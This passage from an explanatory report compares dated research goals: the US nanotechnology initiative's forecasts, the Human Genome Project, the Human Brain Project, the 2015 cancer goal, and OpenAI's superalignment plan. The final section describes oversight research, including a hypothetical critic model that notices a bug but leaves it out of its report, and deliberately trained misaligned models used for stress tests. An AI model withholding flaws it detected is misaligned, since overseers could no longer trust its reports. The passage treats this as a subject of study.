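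Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that a machine working in water could not make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. (Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids, but this would not have enabled Drexler's machines to make steel.) A machine that worked dry, Smalley argued, would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that his factories would use computers, conveyors and positioning arms instead of enzymes. Holding molecules in exactly the right place, he said, would speed up the desired reaction and prevent most unwanted ones. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions Drexler could rely on was probably "a very, very short list".

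The real disagreement between Smalley and Drexler was therefore about how many reactions a machine can control by position alone. Answering that question required experiments, and neither man had any to offer. Smalley gave good reasons to expect great difficulty, but he did not prove that assemblers were impossible. Drexler had published theoretical work for two decades but had no device, and he accepted that building one would take a long, multi-stage engineering effort.

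Smalley and Drexler were also arguing about money. Smalley believed that frightening stories about self-copying robots threatened public support for research, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought the belief that assemblers were impossible was slowing American progress, and he asked for an independent scientific review.

### How officials separated the programme from the vision

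The initiative defined nanotechnology by size, which made the separation easy. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. To count as nanotechnology, work had to be done at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres and use the new properties matter can have at that scale. Silver particles, for example, look gold at 100 nanometres, green at 80 and blue at 40. Both an assembler and a better coating would meet this definition, so a programme could succeed under it without building the kind of machine Drexler described.

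Roco wrote that before 1998 people had seen nanotechnology more as "science fiction". He credited a 1999 planning report with making it seem a realistic prospect for the next 15 to 30 years, and the initiative with winning over industry. By 2003 so many people were using "nanotechnology" for other work that Drexler had renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

Congress put the initiative into law that December, two days after the letters appeared. The Act ordered a single study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves. This was close to the review Drexler wanted. In 2006 a National Academies committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient his kind of manufacturing might become, and it recommended experiments to find out. The committee left the question more open than Smalley had, but no large federal programme followed.

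An essay in The New Atlantis argued that lawmakers who talked about nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's factories, not "stain-free nano-pants". If so, an extravagant promise helped to win funding for a programme whose leaders had disowned it. It's hard to know how much it helped, because Congress had more ordinary reasons to spend the money, such as competition with Japan, whose government was spending at least as much as the American one in 2001, according to Roco's figures. Officials also never dropped the vision completely. In slides he presented in 2012, published by the National Nanotechnology Initiative, Roco still projected that "molecular nanosystems", including devices designed atom by atom, would arrive around 2015 to 2020.

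### The trillion-dollar forecast

The initiative's best-known dated claim, which came from an NSF workshop in 2000, was that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015. Roco gave two versions of it in one 2001 paper. In the summary he wrote that worldwide annual production would exceed $1 trillion in 10 to 15 years, but in the body he wrote that about $1 trillion of products would be "affected by" nanotechnology, an estimate based on information from industry. The second version is much weaker, because nanotechnology can affect a product without accounting for much of its value.

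Roco then assumed that each worker would produce $0.5 million a year, which gave a forecast of 2 million nanotechnology workers. He divided them among countries according to who was buying a certain kind of microscope. He showed how he had made these rough calculations, but people who repeated the results were less careful. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* quotes a consultancy, Cientifica, that put the NSF's forecast at over 200 million workers, which would mean each produced only $5,000 a year.

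By 2007 Cientifica was forecasting a nanotechnology market of $2.95 trillion by 2015, and another firm, Lux Research, was forecasting $2.9 trillion by 2014. Both forecasts included the full price of any product with some nanotechnology in it. A $100 dose of a drug counted as $100 even if it contained 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, and a Chevrolet Impala with nanoparticles in one component counted at its full price. By Lux's own estimates, nanomaterials would make up about a quarter of one percent of the 2010 total.

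Nanowerk's criticism is convincing, but counting only the 10 cents would also be wrong. Suppose the drug would sell for $80 without the nanomaterial because it would work less well. The nanomaterial then adds about $20 of value, which is 200 times its cost and a fifth of the price of the dose. Measuring nanotechnology's contribution would require an estimate like this for every product, and none of the headline figures is based on such estimates.

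#### Did it come true?

PCI Magazine's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available* reports that Lux found more than $1 trillion in worldwide revenue from "nano-enabled products" in 2013. By that count, the forecast came true two years early. But Nanowerk (2010) described a study that counted only nanomaterials, tools and devices, and projected a market of about $26 billion in 2015, less than 3% of the forecast.

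Several other estimates fall between these two. *The long view of nanotechnology development* (Roco, 2011) estimates the value of the world market based on the new knowledge. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy* uses census returns from companies that described nanotechnology research as their main business. *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023) presents a study of selected nanotechnology companies, commissioned by the initiative, with and without the chip industry.

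| What the estimate includes | Place and year | Annual value |
|---|---|---|
| Full price of nano-enabled products (Lux Research) | World, 2013 | Over $1 trillion |
| Market resting on new nanoscale knowledge (Roco) | World, 2009 | About $250 billion |
| Nanomaterials, tools and devices only (Nanowerk) | World, 2015 (forecast) | About $26 billion |
| Selected companies plus microelectronics and semiconductors (Kiley) | US, 2022 | $268–297 billion |
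| Selected companies only (Kiley) | US, 2022 | $67–83 billion |
| Companies that call themselves nanotechnology research firms (census) | US, 2017 | $42 billion |

The forecast was probably right under the wording "affected by", but far too high under the wording most people remember, a trillion-dollar nanotechnology industry. Even the favourable result deserves some caution, because a National Academies committee that examined an earlier set of Lux estimates could not verify their basis.

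Kiley also reports that the selected companies had revenue of close to $1 trillion over two decades, and compares this with about $40 billion of federal investment. The old forecast was for one year's production worldwide, so this total does not show that it came true. The comparison also doesn't give a rate of return, because revenue is not profit and some of these companies would have made and sold similar products without the initiative.

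### What an umbrella term does to the figures

Nanotechnology is probably the clearest modern example of an umbrella term. Borup and Konrad describe how it gathered existing work in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry under one heading, which some scientists found limiting as well as useful. In a letter introducing the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), the White House openly presented the field as growing out of advances in chemistry, physics, biology, engineering, medicine and materials research. Agencies were already paying for research that fitted the definition, so Roco could report that the government had spent $116 million on nanotechnology in 1997, three years before the initiative.

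Researchers had good reason to call their work nanotechnology once the label brought funding. This wasn't necessarily dishonest, because a chemist's catalyst particles really are nanoscale. But relabeling makes the field's growth hard to measure. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on chemistry and classes $20 million of it as nanotechnology. If it classes $40 million that way the next year, reported nanotechnology spending doubles even if the research hasn't changed.

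The initiative's budget is open to this problem because it has no appropriation of its own and is the sum of what each agency reports. NASA reported $11.6 million in 2022 and $80.1 million in 2024. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) notes that the later figure includes work in NASA's science directorate that the agency had not previously reported. The council's chart of yearly funding also leaves out $2.9 billion that a federal medical emergency agency invested in 2020, which would more than double that year's total.

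Estimates of jobs and papers have similar weaknesses. The National Academies committee that examined Lux's figures noted that the number of manufacturing jobs did not change in 2004, which suggested that companies were moving existing workers to nano-enabled products. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* counts papers with a word beginning "nano" in the title, abstract or keywords, excluding units such as "nanosecond", so its count partly reflects how fashionable the word is. China overtook the United States in patents in 2010 and in papers in 2013, so its lead is unlikely to be due only to more use of the word.

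The chip industry had the largest effect on the totals. Manufacturers had been making circuits smaller for decades, and once the features were below 100 nanometres, analysts could count the whole industry as nanotechnology. Chip makers would almost certainly have reached that size without a national initiative, so a forecast that includes them could have come true even if the initiative had achieved nothing.

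### The initiative in 2025 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* puts spending from the launch through 2016 at about $21.8 billion, with regular annual funding peaking at $1.9 billion in 2010 and falling by a quarter by 2016. Spending later recovered, reaching $2.25 billion in 2024 and an estimated $2.12 billion in 2025. The Trump administration requested $1.45 billion for 2026, almost a third less than the 2025 estimate. That request would bring the total since the launch to nearly $47 billion.

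The proposed cut is weak evidence that officials had lost faith in nanotechnology. The budget proposed reducing the NSF's share from $404 million to $131 million, but it also proposed cutting the whole foundation by more than half. It proposed increasing the Department of War's share. These are also only requests, and Congress decides what agencies receive.

Two official reviews had already disagreed about what to do with the initiative. One of them, PCAST's *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023), by the president's science advisers, recommended ending or substantially revising the 2003 Act because the field had matured. The advisers found that agencies now tended to ask for solutions to a problem, such as a lighter heat shield for spacecraft, and let researchers decide whether to use nanotechnology. They still wanted federal research and coordination to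 continue. In van Lente's terms, they were proposing to close a protected space that the field no longer needed, unlike the gene therapy panel, which had wanted to close one because its field had not justified the protection.

The National Academies committee disagreed in 2025, calling it a false perception that nanotechnology no longer needed coordination. It warned that the United States was losing its lead and its laboratories were ageing. It wanted Congress to renew the programme as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and focus it on equipment, facilities and staff. In April 2026 the initiative was still considering this advice.

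Neither review tested the promises of 2000. The National Academies explain that each recent review had a narrower task. The 2013 committee looked at technology transfer and management, the 2016 committee at commercialization and facilities, and the 2020 committee at how the United States compared with other countries.

### A promise that is hard to miss

If any useful product with small enough parts counts as a success, the initiative could hardly fail. This suited its backers, but they learned little from the results. When the fusion planners of 1976 did not get their demonstration plant, anyone could compare the budget they had requested with the one they received. Nobody can make a similar comparison for nanotechnology, because no one stated in advance which products the money should produce or what would have happened without it. National Cancer Institute officials hoped nanotechnology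 would help meet the institute's goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015, which was specific enough for people to see that it was missed.

Governments can also fit a broad promise to their own priorities. In 2023 President Biden's science advisers praised nanotechnology for cheaper solar power and better batteries, and suggested it could help capture carbon. In 2026 the Trump administration listed improved oil production and refining among nanotechnology's uses and linked it to "American energy dominance". Both may be right, since nanoscale materials are useful in many industries. But promises broad enough to fit opposite energy policies give funders little to check.

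Defenders reply that the work led to real products. PCAST lists the fatty nanoparticles that carry the genetic material in COVID-19 vaccines, as well as cancer treatments, batteries and advanced chips. These are important technologies, and nobody could reasonably expect a basic research programme to have named them all in 2000. It's much less clear how much the initiative contributed to each. PCAST also counts six Nobel Prizes for nanoscale research, but at least three are hard to credit to the initiative. Smalley and his colleagues won theirs four years before it began, the 2007 physics prize was for a discovery made in France and Germany in 1988, and the 2010 physics prize was for work on graphene at Manchester in England.

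The case for the shared facilities is stronger, partly because the agencies clearly paid for them, which is harder to show for a share of the world's chip sales. Clean rooms and powerful electron microscopes cost more than most universities or small companies can afford, and federal agencies built networks of them that outsiders could use. In 2022 researchers spent nearly a million hours in the 16 main sites of the NSF's network, and users from outside those sites accounted for a quarter of that time. The National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025) describes the shared network as one of the initiative's major successes.

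Even for the facilities, the evidence could be better. The 2025 committee found that many of them judged themselves mainly by papers and citations, which are poor measures of training or commercial use, and that nobody collected results from all the sites in one place. Only about a tenth of the initiative's funding went to infrastructure. If Congress renamed the programme after its facilities, it would be making a smaller promise than the one made in 2000, but people could check it by finding out whether the machines work and who gets to use them.

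## What separates dated research goals that are met from those that are missed?

Nanotechnology's backers never said what would count as failure. Three other large research programmes each had a target result and a date, so people could judge whether they succeeded. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of reading the sequence of human DNA by the end of 2005, and it finished in 2003. The Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, followed a claim that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years, but they did not do so. In 2003 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, but almost 600,000 Americans died of cancer that year.

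One explanation is that teams meet their dates when the remaining work is mostly scaling up what they can already do, and miss them when they still have to discover how to reach the goal. The three cases fit this explanation, but it is harder to apply before anyone knows the outcome.

| | Human Genome Project | Human Brain Project | 2015 cancer goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | An accurate sequence of nearly all the gene-containing DNA | A simulated human brain, in the founder's public claims | No suffering or death due to cancer |
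| Date | End of 2005 | Ten years, counted from 2009 or from the 2013 launch | 2015 |
| Conditions | About $3 billion in 1991 dollars | About €1 billion | Growing budgets, mentioned only later |
| Judge | Anyone who examined the public data | Reviewers appointed by the European Commission | Nobody named |
| Outcome | Finished in April 2003 for $2.7 billion | Closed in 2023 without the simulation, after receiving €607 million | 595,930 US cancer deaths in 2015 |

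### The Human Genome Project

Chemists could read short stretches of DNA by the late 1970s, but too slowly and expensively to cover the three billion letters of the human genome. Much of the project therefore consisted of making a known process faster and cheaper. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* lists a target of sequencing 500 million letters a year for less than 25 cents each. By November 2002 the laboratories could sequence more than 1,400 million a year for less than 9 cents each. At that rate, covering the genome once would take just over two years and cost less than $270 million, compared with six years and up to $750 million at the target rate.

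The project also had goals due long before the sequence. One was a map of 600 to 1,500 genetic markers, known points along the chromosomes that help researchers find their place. By September 1994 the researchers had mapped 3,000. The planners had already revised their first five-year plan in 1993 because work was going faster than expected, and they wrote a final plan in 1998. They therefore set some of their goals after several years' experience, which makes it less impressive that they met them all. The project also beat the estimate Congress heard at the start, which is a better test. It finished two and a half years early and about 10% under budget, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's press release *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

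"Finished" meant that a sequence had fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and had gaps only in regions that existing technology could not reliably read. In 2003 fewer than 400 of these gaps remained. The definition excluded the work that needed a new method, and researchers did not publish a human genome without gaps until 2022. But a team had already met the definition for a single chromosome in 1999, so nobody invented it in 2003 to rescue the project.

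The medical promises had no such standard. When the project finished, its leader, Francis Collins, said that "the medical advances promised from the project" could now come much faster, but he gave no date or number. By then researchers had identified more than 1,400 disease genes, up from fewer than 100 in 1990, but finding a gene is only the first step towards a treatment. Doctors knew which gene was faulty in Ashanthi DeSilva when they treated her in 1990, yet the United States approved no gene therapy until 2017. Laboratories could sequence faster by adding better machines, but new treatments also depended on discoveries about how genes cause disease and how to correct faulty ones, which came much more slowly.

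### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, began in 2005 by modelling a small part of a rat's brain, a column of about 10,000 nerve cells. Boston University's *Mind over matter* reports that in 2006 he told an audience the larger task "may not be completed in our lifetime". His predictions then became bolder. By 2008 the column was running, and *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) quotes him as saying, "Now we just have to scale it up". (Lehrer later admitted inventing quotations in other work, but this one fits what Markram was saying in public.) In a 2009 talk Markram said of simulating the human brain, "We can do it within 10 years." The human brain has 86 billion nerve cells, 8.6 million times as many as the column.

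The European Commission was then planning to give about €1 billion each to two "flagship" projects, partly to help European industry catch up in computing. In Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director, says Markram told officials "exactly what they wanted to hear". Ebell also describes a "feedback loop" in which somebody at a meeting asked for more exciting wording, the promises grew, and everyone, including the scientists, repeated them. A jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, chose the project from six finalists. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, but most came from other fields.

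In 2014 Markram and the project's two other leaders cut a large part of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and 18 laboratories left the project. That July, neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which soon had more than 800 signatures. They complained that the project's approach was too narrow and might well fail, and they threatened to boycott its partner programmes. A committee of 27 scientists then examined both sides' arguments, and all but two of its members agreed with the critics on almost every point. The committee also found that Markram was a member of all the advisory boards and also reported to them. In 2015 the project replaced its three-person executive committee with a larger board, restored the cognitive research and focused more on data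 and software.

The project closed in 2023 without having simulated a whole human brain. It had produced detailed maps of at least 200 brain regions and models of individual patients' brains that surgeons were testing in epilepsy treatment, according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, which Scientific American published at the time.

The official assessment was much more favourable. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) praised the project's results in brain mapping, medicine, computing and robotics, as well as EBRAINS, an online collection of data, models and computing tools. They found that the project had exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. They described its specific objective as building computing infrastructure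 for brain research. This was partly fair, because the original grant proposal had promised such infrastructure and only "ultimately" a system with the brain's computational abilities, but a widely used database is not what Markram described in 2009.

### The 2015 cancer goal

Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the NCI, announced his goal in a speech to the institute's advisory board in February 2003. *2015* (Miller, 2003), an interview on the institute's website, reports that he expected to eliminate some cancers and turn others into conditions that people live with, like diabetes, rather than cure every cancer.

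When the board met again in June, Susan Love, a surgeon, called the goal valid but asked, "how are you going to measure it?" Von Eschenbach replied that the institute still had to develop the measures, but said deaths from cancer should eventually fall to zero. He also refused to write a plan and described his approach as "ready, fire, steer", according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003). The institute published a plan three years later, according to Oncology News International's *NCI Outlines Strategies to End Ca Death by 2015*.

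He argued mainly that knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially. He compared it to a penny that doubles every day and is worth more than $5 million on day 30, and he told the board that cancer research was around day 20. The penny is worth $5,243 on day 20, so by this analogy research had ten doublings to go in twelve years. As evidence of the growth, he cited the number of published cancer papers, which had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. That is three and a half doublings in 32 years, or one every nine years, and at that rate ten more would take about 90 years.

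The comparison also made the goal hard to test early, because a doubling penny grows by only small amounts at first. Von Eschenbach expected incremental gains until 2007 or 2010, so disappointing results before then would not have counted against him.

In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would cost to end all suffering and death from cancer by 2010. Von Eschenbach told him it would take about $600 million more a year. In its written answer, published in *Director's Update* (von Eschenbach, 2005), the institute put the figure at $4.2 billion over five years, or about $840 million a year, and added that even this might not be enough. By early 2006 von Eschenbach was explaining that the goal had assumed growing budgets, and that the date might be 2014 or 2016. Goldberg (2006), in *Alliteration And Prayer Were His Tools For Making Progress Possible For People*, reports that by May he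 had stopped mentioning the goal in his speeches as acting head of the FDA.

CDC's *Mortality in the United States, 2015* records about 4,200 more cancer deaths in 2015 than in 2014, although the age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by almost 2%.

### Does scaling explain the difference?

A less famous cancer goal tests the explanation better. In 1996 the American Cancer Society, a charity, challenged the United States to halve its cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. The American Cancer Society (2016) estimates that the rate fell by 26%, just over half the goal. The largest falls were in cancers that doctors already had ways to prevent, detect early or treat. Among men, death rates fell by 45% for lung cancer, 47% for colorectal cancer and 53% for prostate cancer. For cancers outside the main groups, they fell by only 13% among men and 17% among women.

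This comparison is useful because it covers different diseases in one country over the same years. But lung cancer deaths among women fell by only 8%, even though doctors knew how to prevent most of these deaths. A known method still has to reach people, which here meant persuading them not to smoke decades before they might fall ill.

The European Commission's other flagship, which developed uses for the material graphene, also seems to support the explanation. Scientific American noted in 2015 that the graphene project had avoided controversy, and that its engineering task did not require researchers to fill vast gaps in basic knowledge. But the project's management was also more open than the Human Brain Project's, so either difference could explain its smoother start.

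The bigger difficulty is telling beforehand whether a project needs scaling or discovery. Markram believed he only had to scale up, and so in a sense did the builders of the National Ignition Facility, whose computer models had predicted that a bigger laser would ignite the fuel. Many scientists in 1990 thought the genome project's goals might be out of reach. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended the project in 1988, recalled that its members had not been sure even 99.9% accuracy was possible. If the project had failed, people might now say it had obviously needed a discovery.

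Discovery can also be quick. Larry Norton, a cancer specialist on the NCI's board, supported the 2015 goal partly because he had seen childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer go from almost always fatal to usually curable during his career.

Anyone who picks famous cases after learning how they ended can easily find a pattern. Labelling these three projects "scaling" or "discovery" by coin toss would match the outcomes one time in eight. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues reduced this problem in their study of medical promises by choosing 101 articles according to when and where they appeared. To test the scaling explanation properly, researchers would ask experts to label many projects at launch and then check the results years later. The Human Brain Project's critics did something similar when they argued that neuroscience needed more basic research before a computer model could be useful,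 as Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reports. They were right, although sceptics of the genome project had been wrong.

A more practical test may be whether the team has already completed a small piece of the result to the final standard. The genome researchers had done this by 1999, when they finished one chromosome to the standard they would use for the rest. Markram had a running model of a column, but critics said it could do very little that was useful or explained how a brain works. Futurism's *Oversold Science* quotes the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, who thought a full simulation should be possible once neuroscience was "finished", but would be difficult as a step toward finishing it.

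### Are ambitious dates worth it?

An ambitious goal can attract money and people that a modest one would not. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who did not work on the Human Brain Project, doubts that it would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". He also credits the project with creating communities of scientists that will outlast it. A date can add urgency and give separate organizations a reason to cooperate. Von Eschenbach said his goal was meant to focus the institute's efforts, and he presented a new partnership with the FDA to speed up drug approvals as part of the strategy for reaching it.

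The American Cancer Society concluded that the best goals require extra effort, and that unrealistic ones "tend to paralyze us". Its next, more cautious target was a 40% fall in the death rate between 2015 and 2035, a figure it calculated by applying the trends among college graduates to the whole population (American Cancer Society, 2019).

The main objection to deadlines is that they draw money away from slower work. In 1961 the physicist Alvin Weinberg warned that large research budgets favoured "the spectacular rather than the perceptive". The Human Brain Project's leaders cut cognitive neuroscience, which their critics considered essential to understanding the brain. By 2004 the NCI's budget growth had slowed, and von Eschenbach began reviewing which programmes to end or shrink so that he could move money to "more strategically focused areas". Deadlines may also encourage shortcuts,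 such as launching a programme before deciding how to measure its success.

These examples don't prove that the dates caused the harm. The NCI would have had to make choices on a tight budget anyway, and the dispute over the Human Brain Project was partly about who controlled the money. But the genome project suggests that an ambitious result can be achieved without an aggressive deadline. Its planners allowed 15 years, which was more than they needed, and still attracted laboratories in six countries.

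### Stating conditions and setting milestones

Funders learn little from a missed date if they can't tell what went wrong. Planners can help by stating the conditions in advance, as the fusion planners did in 1976 when they gave a yearly budget for each date. Von Eschenbach made growing budgets part of his explanation only after growth had slowed, so nobody knows what he would have promised for a flat budget.

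But a long list of conditions can become an excuse. If a goal depends on five independent conditions and each has an 80% chance of holding, all five will hold about a third of the time. The other two-thirds of the time, the team can blame a failed condition rather than its own forecast.

Interim milestones can reveal a problem years before the final date. CancerNetwork's *ACS may miss its goal of decreasing ca incidence by 25%* reported that researchers, using figures up to about 2004, estimated that the American Cancer Society's goal of halving the cancer death rate might be only half met. Their estimate proved correct. But death rates change gradually, and a field waiting for a breakthrough may show no similar trend.

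Funders can also tie payment to milestones. Paz-Soldan describes a US programme that gives fusion companies public money only when they hit defined technical targets, modelled on one that helped to build the rocket company SpaceX. Under that earlier programme, NASA agreed in 2006 to pay SpaceX and a second company, Rocketplane Kistler, in instalments to develop spacecraft that could supply the International Space Station. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, and NASA ended the agreement the next year after paying it about $32 million of a possible $207 million. SpaceX reached the station in 2012, roughly three years later than planned. Paying by milestone limited NASA's losses on Rocketplane Kistler, but it did not make SpaceX's dates accurate.

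The choice of milestone also matters. The Human Brain Project's targets for the use of EBRAINS measured whether scientists wanted the tools but could not show whether anyone was closer to simulating a brain.

### Using judges from outside the team

In 1996 the genome laboratories agreed to release new stretches of sequence quickly and automatically, so any biologist could check them for errors and gaps.

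The Human Brain Project shows that the way funders organize a review can affect what they learn from it. In March 2015 the European Commission published the findings of its secret panel, and a few days later the mediation committee released its report. Both called for changes, but the mediators were much more explicit about the conflicts of interest. They had started work only after the open letter, about a year into the project.

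Outsiders have interests too. The open letter's signatories wanted the Commission to either guarantee a proper review or move the project's money to ordinary neuroscience grants, which many of them could have applied for. Their criticism may still be right, but their interest is a reason to include judges who would gain nothing from either verdict.

Whoever judges a research goal also needs a standard to judge it by and some power. The NCI's advisers asked good questions in 2003, but von Eschenbach had given them nothing to measure, and they could only advise him. Their chairman ended the discussion by assuring him of the board's support. OpenAI at least named an outside community as the judge of its superalignment goal, but it set no standard as exact as one error in 10,000 letters.

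### Forecasting from similar projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, recommends starting with the record of other projects instead of the details of one's own. His method, reference-class forecasting, draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that planners pay too little attention to how similar cases turned out. It has three steps:

1. Choose a group of similar projects that have already ended, including the failures.
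2. Find out how far each one overran its original estimate.
3. Adjust the new estimate to match that record.

Suppose a laboratory expects a project to take six years. If half of similar projects took at most 1.5 times as long as planned, and 80% took at most 2.5 times as long, the laboratory has a 50% chance of finishing within nine years and an 80% chance of finishing within fifteen.

In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues showed why such corrections are needed by comparing the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than forecast, and rail projects overran by 45% on average. In 2004 consultants applied the method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh that its promoters expected to cost £320 million. They concluded that the city should allow about £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. The city spent more than £750 million on its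 trams. The plans had changed by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the adjusted forecast was closer than the original, though still much too low.

The method is harder to use in research because there may be few similar projects, and the choice of group affects the answer. It could still have helped with both missed goals. Von Eschenbach noted in 2003 that 100 cancer drugs were in the last stage of trials, while the FDA approved only a handful of drugs each year. Markram had less to go on, but one case was relevant. Biologists had mapped the wiring of a worm with just 302 nerve cells in 1986, and by 2009 nobody had produced a computer model that fully reproduced its behaviour.

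## What did the four-year superalignment goal promise, and where does it stand?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed as of December 2026. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, and people who knew its work said it had received far less computing power than promised. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have continued to work on the problem, and AI systems now do much of that work. But neither Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, nor OpenAI's current chief scientist thinks anyone has solved it.

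| What OpenAI announced in July 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solve the core technical challenges in four years | Not due until July 2027, and not yet solved |
| Build an automated alignment researcher first | Unfinished. AI systems do much of the routine work, but people still plan the research |
| Spend 20% of the computing power secured to date on superintelligence alignment | Disputed. OpenAI says it is keeping a broader version of the pledge |
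| Recruit leading machine learning researchers to a new team | The team had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it in May 2024 |
| Convince the machine learning and safety community | Researchers still disagree about how hard the problem is |

### What OpenAI undertook to do

OpenAI aimed to align superintelligence, a harder target than AI that only matches people, because it did not know how fast the technology would develop. That July, Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the "core technical challenges" meant working out how to align a vastly superhuman system, possibly running as many copies working together, with a set of human values. Choosing those values was a separate question, and other OpenAI teams were responsible for misuse and the safety of current products.

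Making an automated alignment researcher that people could trust would take three kinds of work:

1. **Training.** People cannot reliably judge very difficult work, so they would use other AI systems to help them, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model that people had supervised only on easy tasks behaved on hard ones.
2. **Validation.** Automated tools would search for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model's network.
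3. **Stress testing.** Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their methods caught them.

Leike gave the example of a second AI system that criticizes a program written by the first. A person can often confirm a bug once it is pointed out, even if they would never have found it alone. But the critic might detect a bug and leave it out of its report. To measure this, researchers can plant a flaw in a program, train a copy of the critic to tell the good version from the bad one, and compare its success rate with how often the critic mentions the flaw. If the copy picks out the flawed program 90% of the time but the critic mentions the flaw only 60% of the time, the critic is leaving out many flaws it could have reported.

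Once the automated researcher worked, OpenAI would use it to align a more capable successor, which would help align the next one. Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. The last few per cent matter a great deal, because the share of work left to people limits how much total output can grow, however many computers they buy. Output can grow at most tenfold if people do a tenth of the work, and at most a hundredfold if they do a hundredth.

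Filan objected that a system that can do alignment research has to be creative, good at planning and very good at thinking about misalignment, which sounds like the dangerous kind of system that alignment is for. He asked Leike what would be left for the system to solve if OpenAI could already make it safe. Leike replied that the automated researcher could work on small, separate tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and would not need long-term goals. It also would not have to compete with other companies' products, so OpenAI could accept a less efficient design that was easier to trust. A superintelligence would raise further problems because it would act in every field, and people would want much more certainty about it.

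This answer is reasonable for tasks like writing code but weaker for deciding what to study next. Filan pointed out that a researcher needs the whole project in mind to make that decision well.

#### The appeal to recruits

The announcement also advertised jobs, and that part was the most promotional. OpenAI told machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" and that they could make "enormous contributions". It described alignment as a tractable problem, a forecast that recruits could not easily check. OpenAI had cautioned earlier on the same page that success was not guaranteed.

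The hiring plans were modest. Leike said the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of 2023, and he doubted it would pass a hundred within the four years. He expected most of the growth to come from AI systems, so the plan depended more on computing power than on the number of staff.

### Why four years?

Leike told Filan that the team wanted an ambitious goal that still felt achievable. The date also had to be early enough for the results to be useful if AI improved very fast. He did not derive the four years from an estimate of how long each piece of research would take, but he did work backwards from the date:

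- **Two years, mid-2025.** The team would have a good idea of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and most of the remaining work would be engineering.
- **Three years, mid-2026.** The automated researcher would be mostly finished.
- **Four years, mid-2027.** With its help, the team would have solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence.

The second step depended on AI progress. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was "just not very useful" for alignment research. If later models were no better, the project might take longer. Leike thought this would be a good reason for delay, since superintelligence would also be further off. If AI progressed faster than expected, the team might have less than four years and would have to change its plan.

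Filan asked what would happen if capable models arrived on time but the alignment work did not succeed. "Well, we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal, right?" Leike said, adding that the team was accountable for the goal. That commitment was more than Andrew von Eschenbach offered for the 2015 cancer goal, which had no interim milestones or measure of success. But it depended on Leike and his team still being there to keep it.

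### What the team produced

The team's main publication was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 paper that tested the second half of the training plan. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman model, so the researchers used a weak model to supervise a strong one. They had a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2 label the answers to a set of tasks, which it did with many mistakes, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels. If GPT-4 had simply copied the weaker model, it would have made the same mistakes.

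The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models this training closed. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and GPT-4 gets 90% when it learns from correct labels. If GPT-4 gets 84% after learning from the weak model's labels, it has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the gap. With the researchers' best method, GPT-4 recovered about that share on a range of language tasks. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%. The second result is more worrying because companies use such predictions to train their products.

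The paper's experiment showed that a strong model can learn more than its weaker teacher's labels contain, at least on tasks that already appear in the human writing the strong model learned from. It didn't test whether a weaker model could restrain a stronger one that was trying to deceive it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, is therefore too generous in describing the paper as success in getting a weaker model to control a stronger one.

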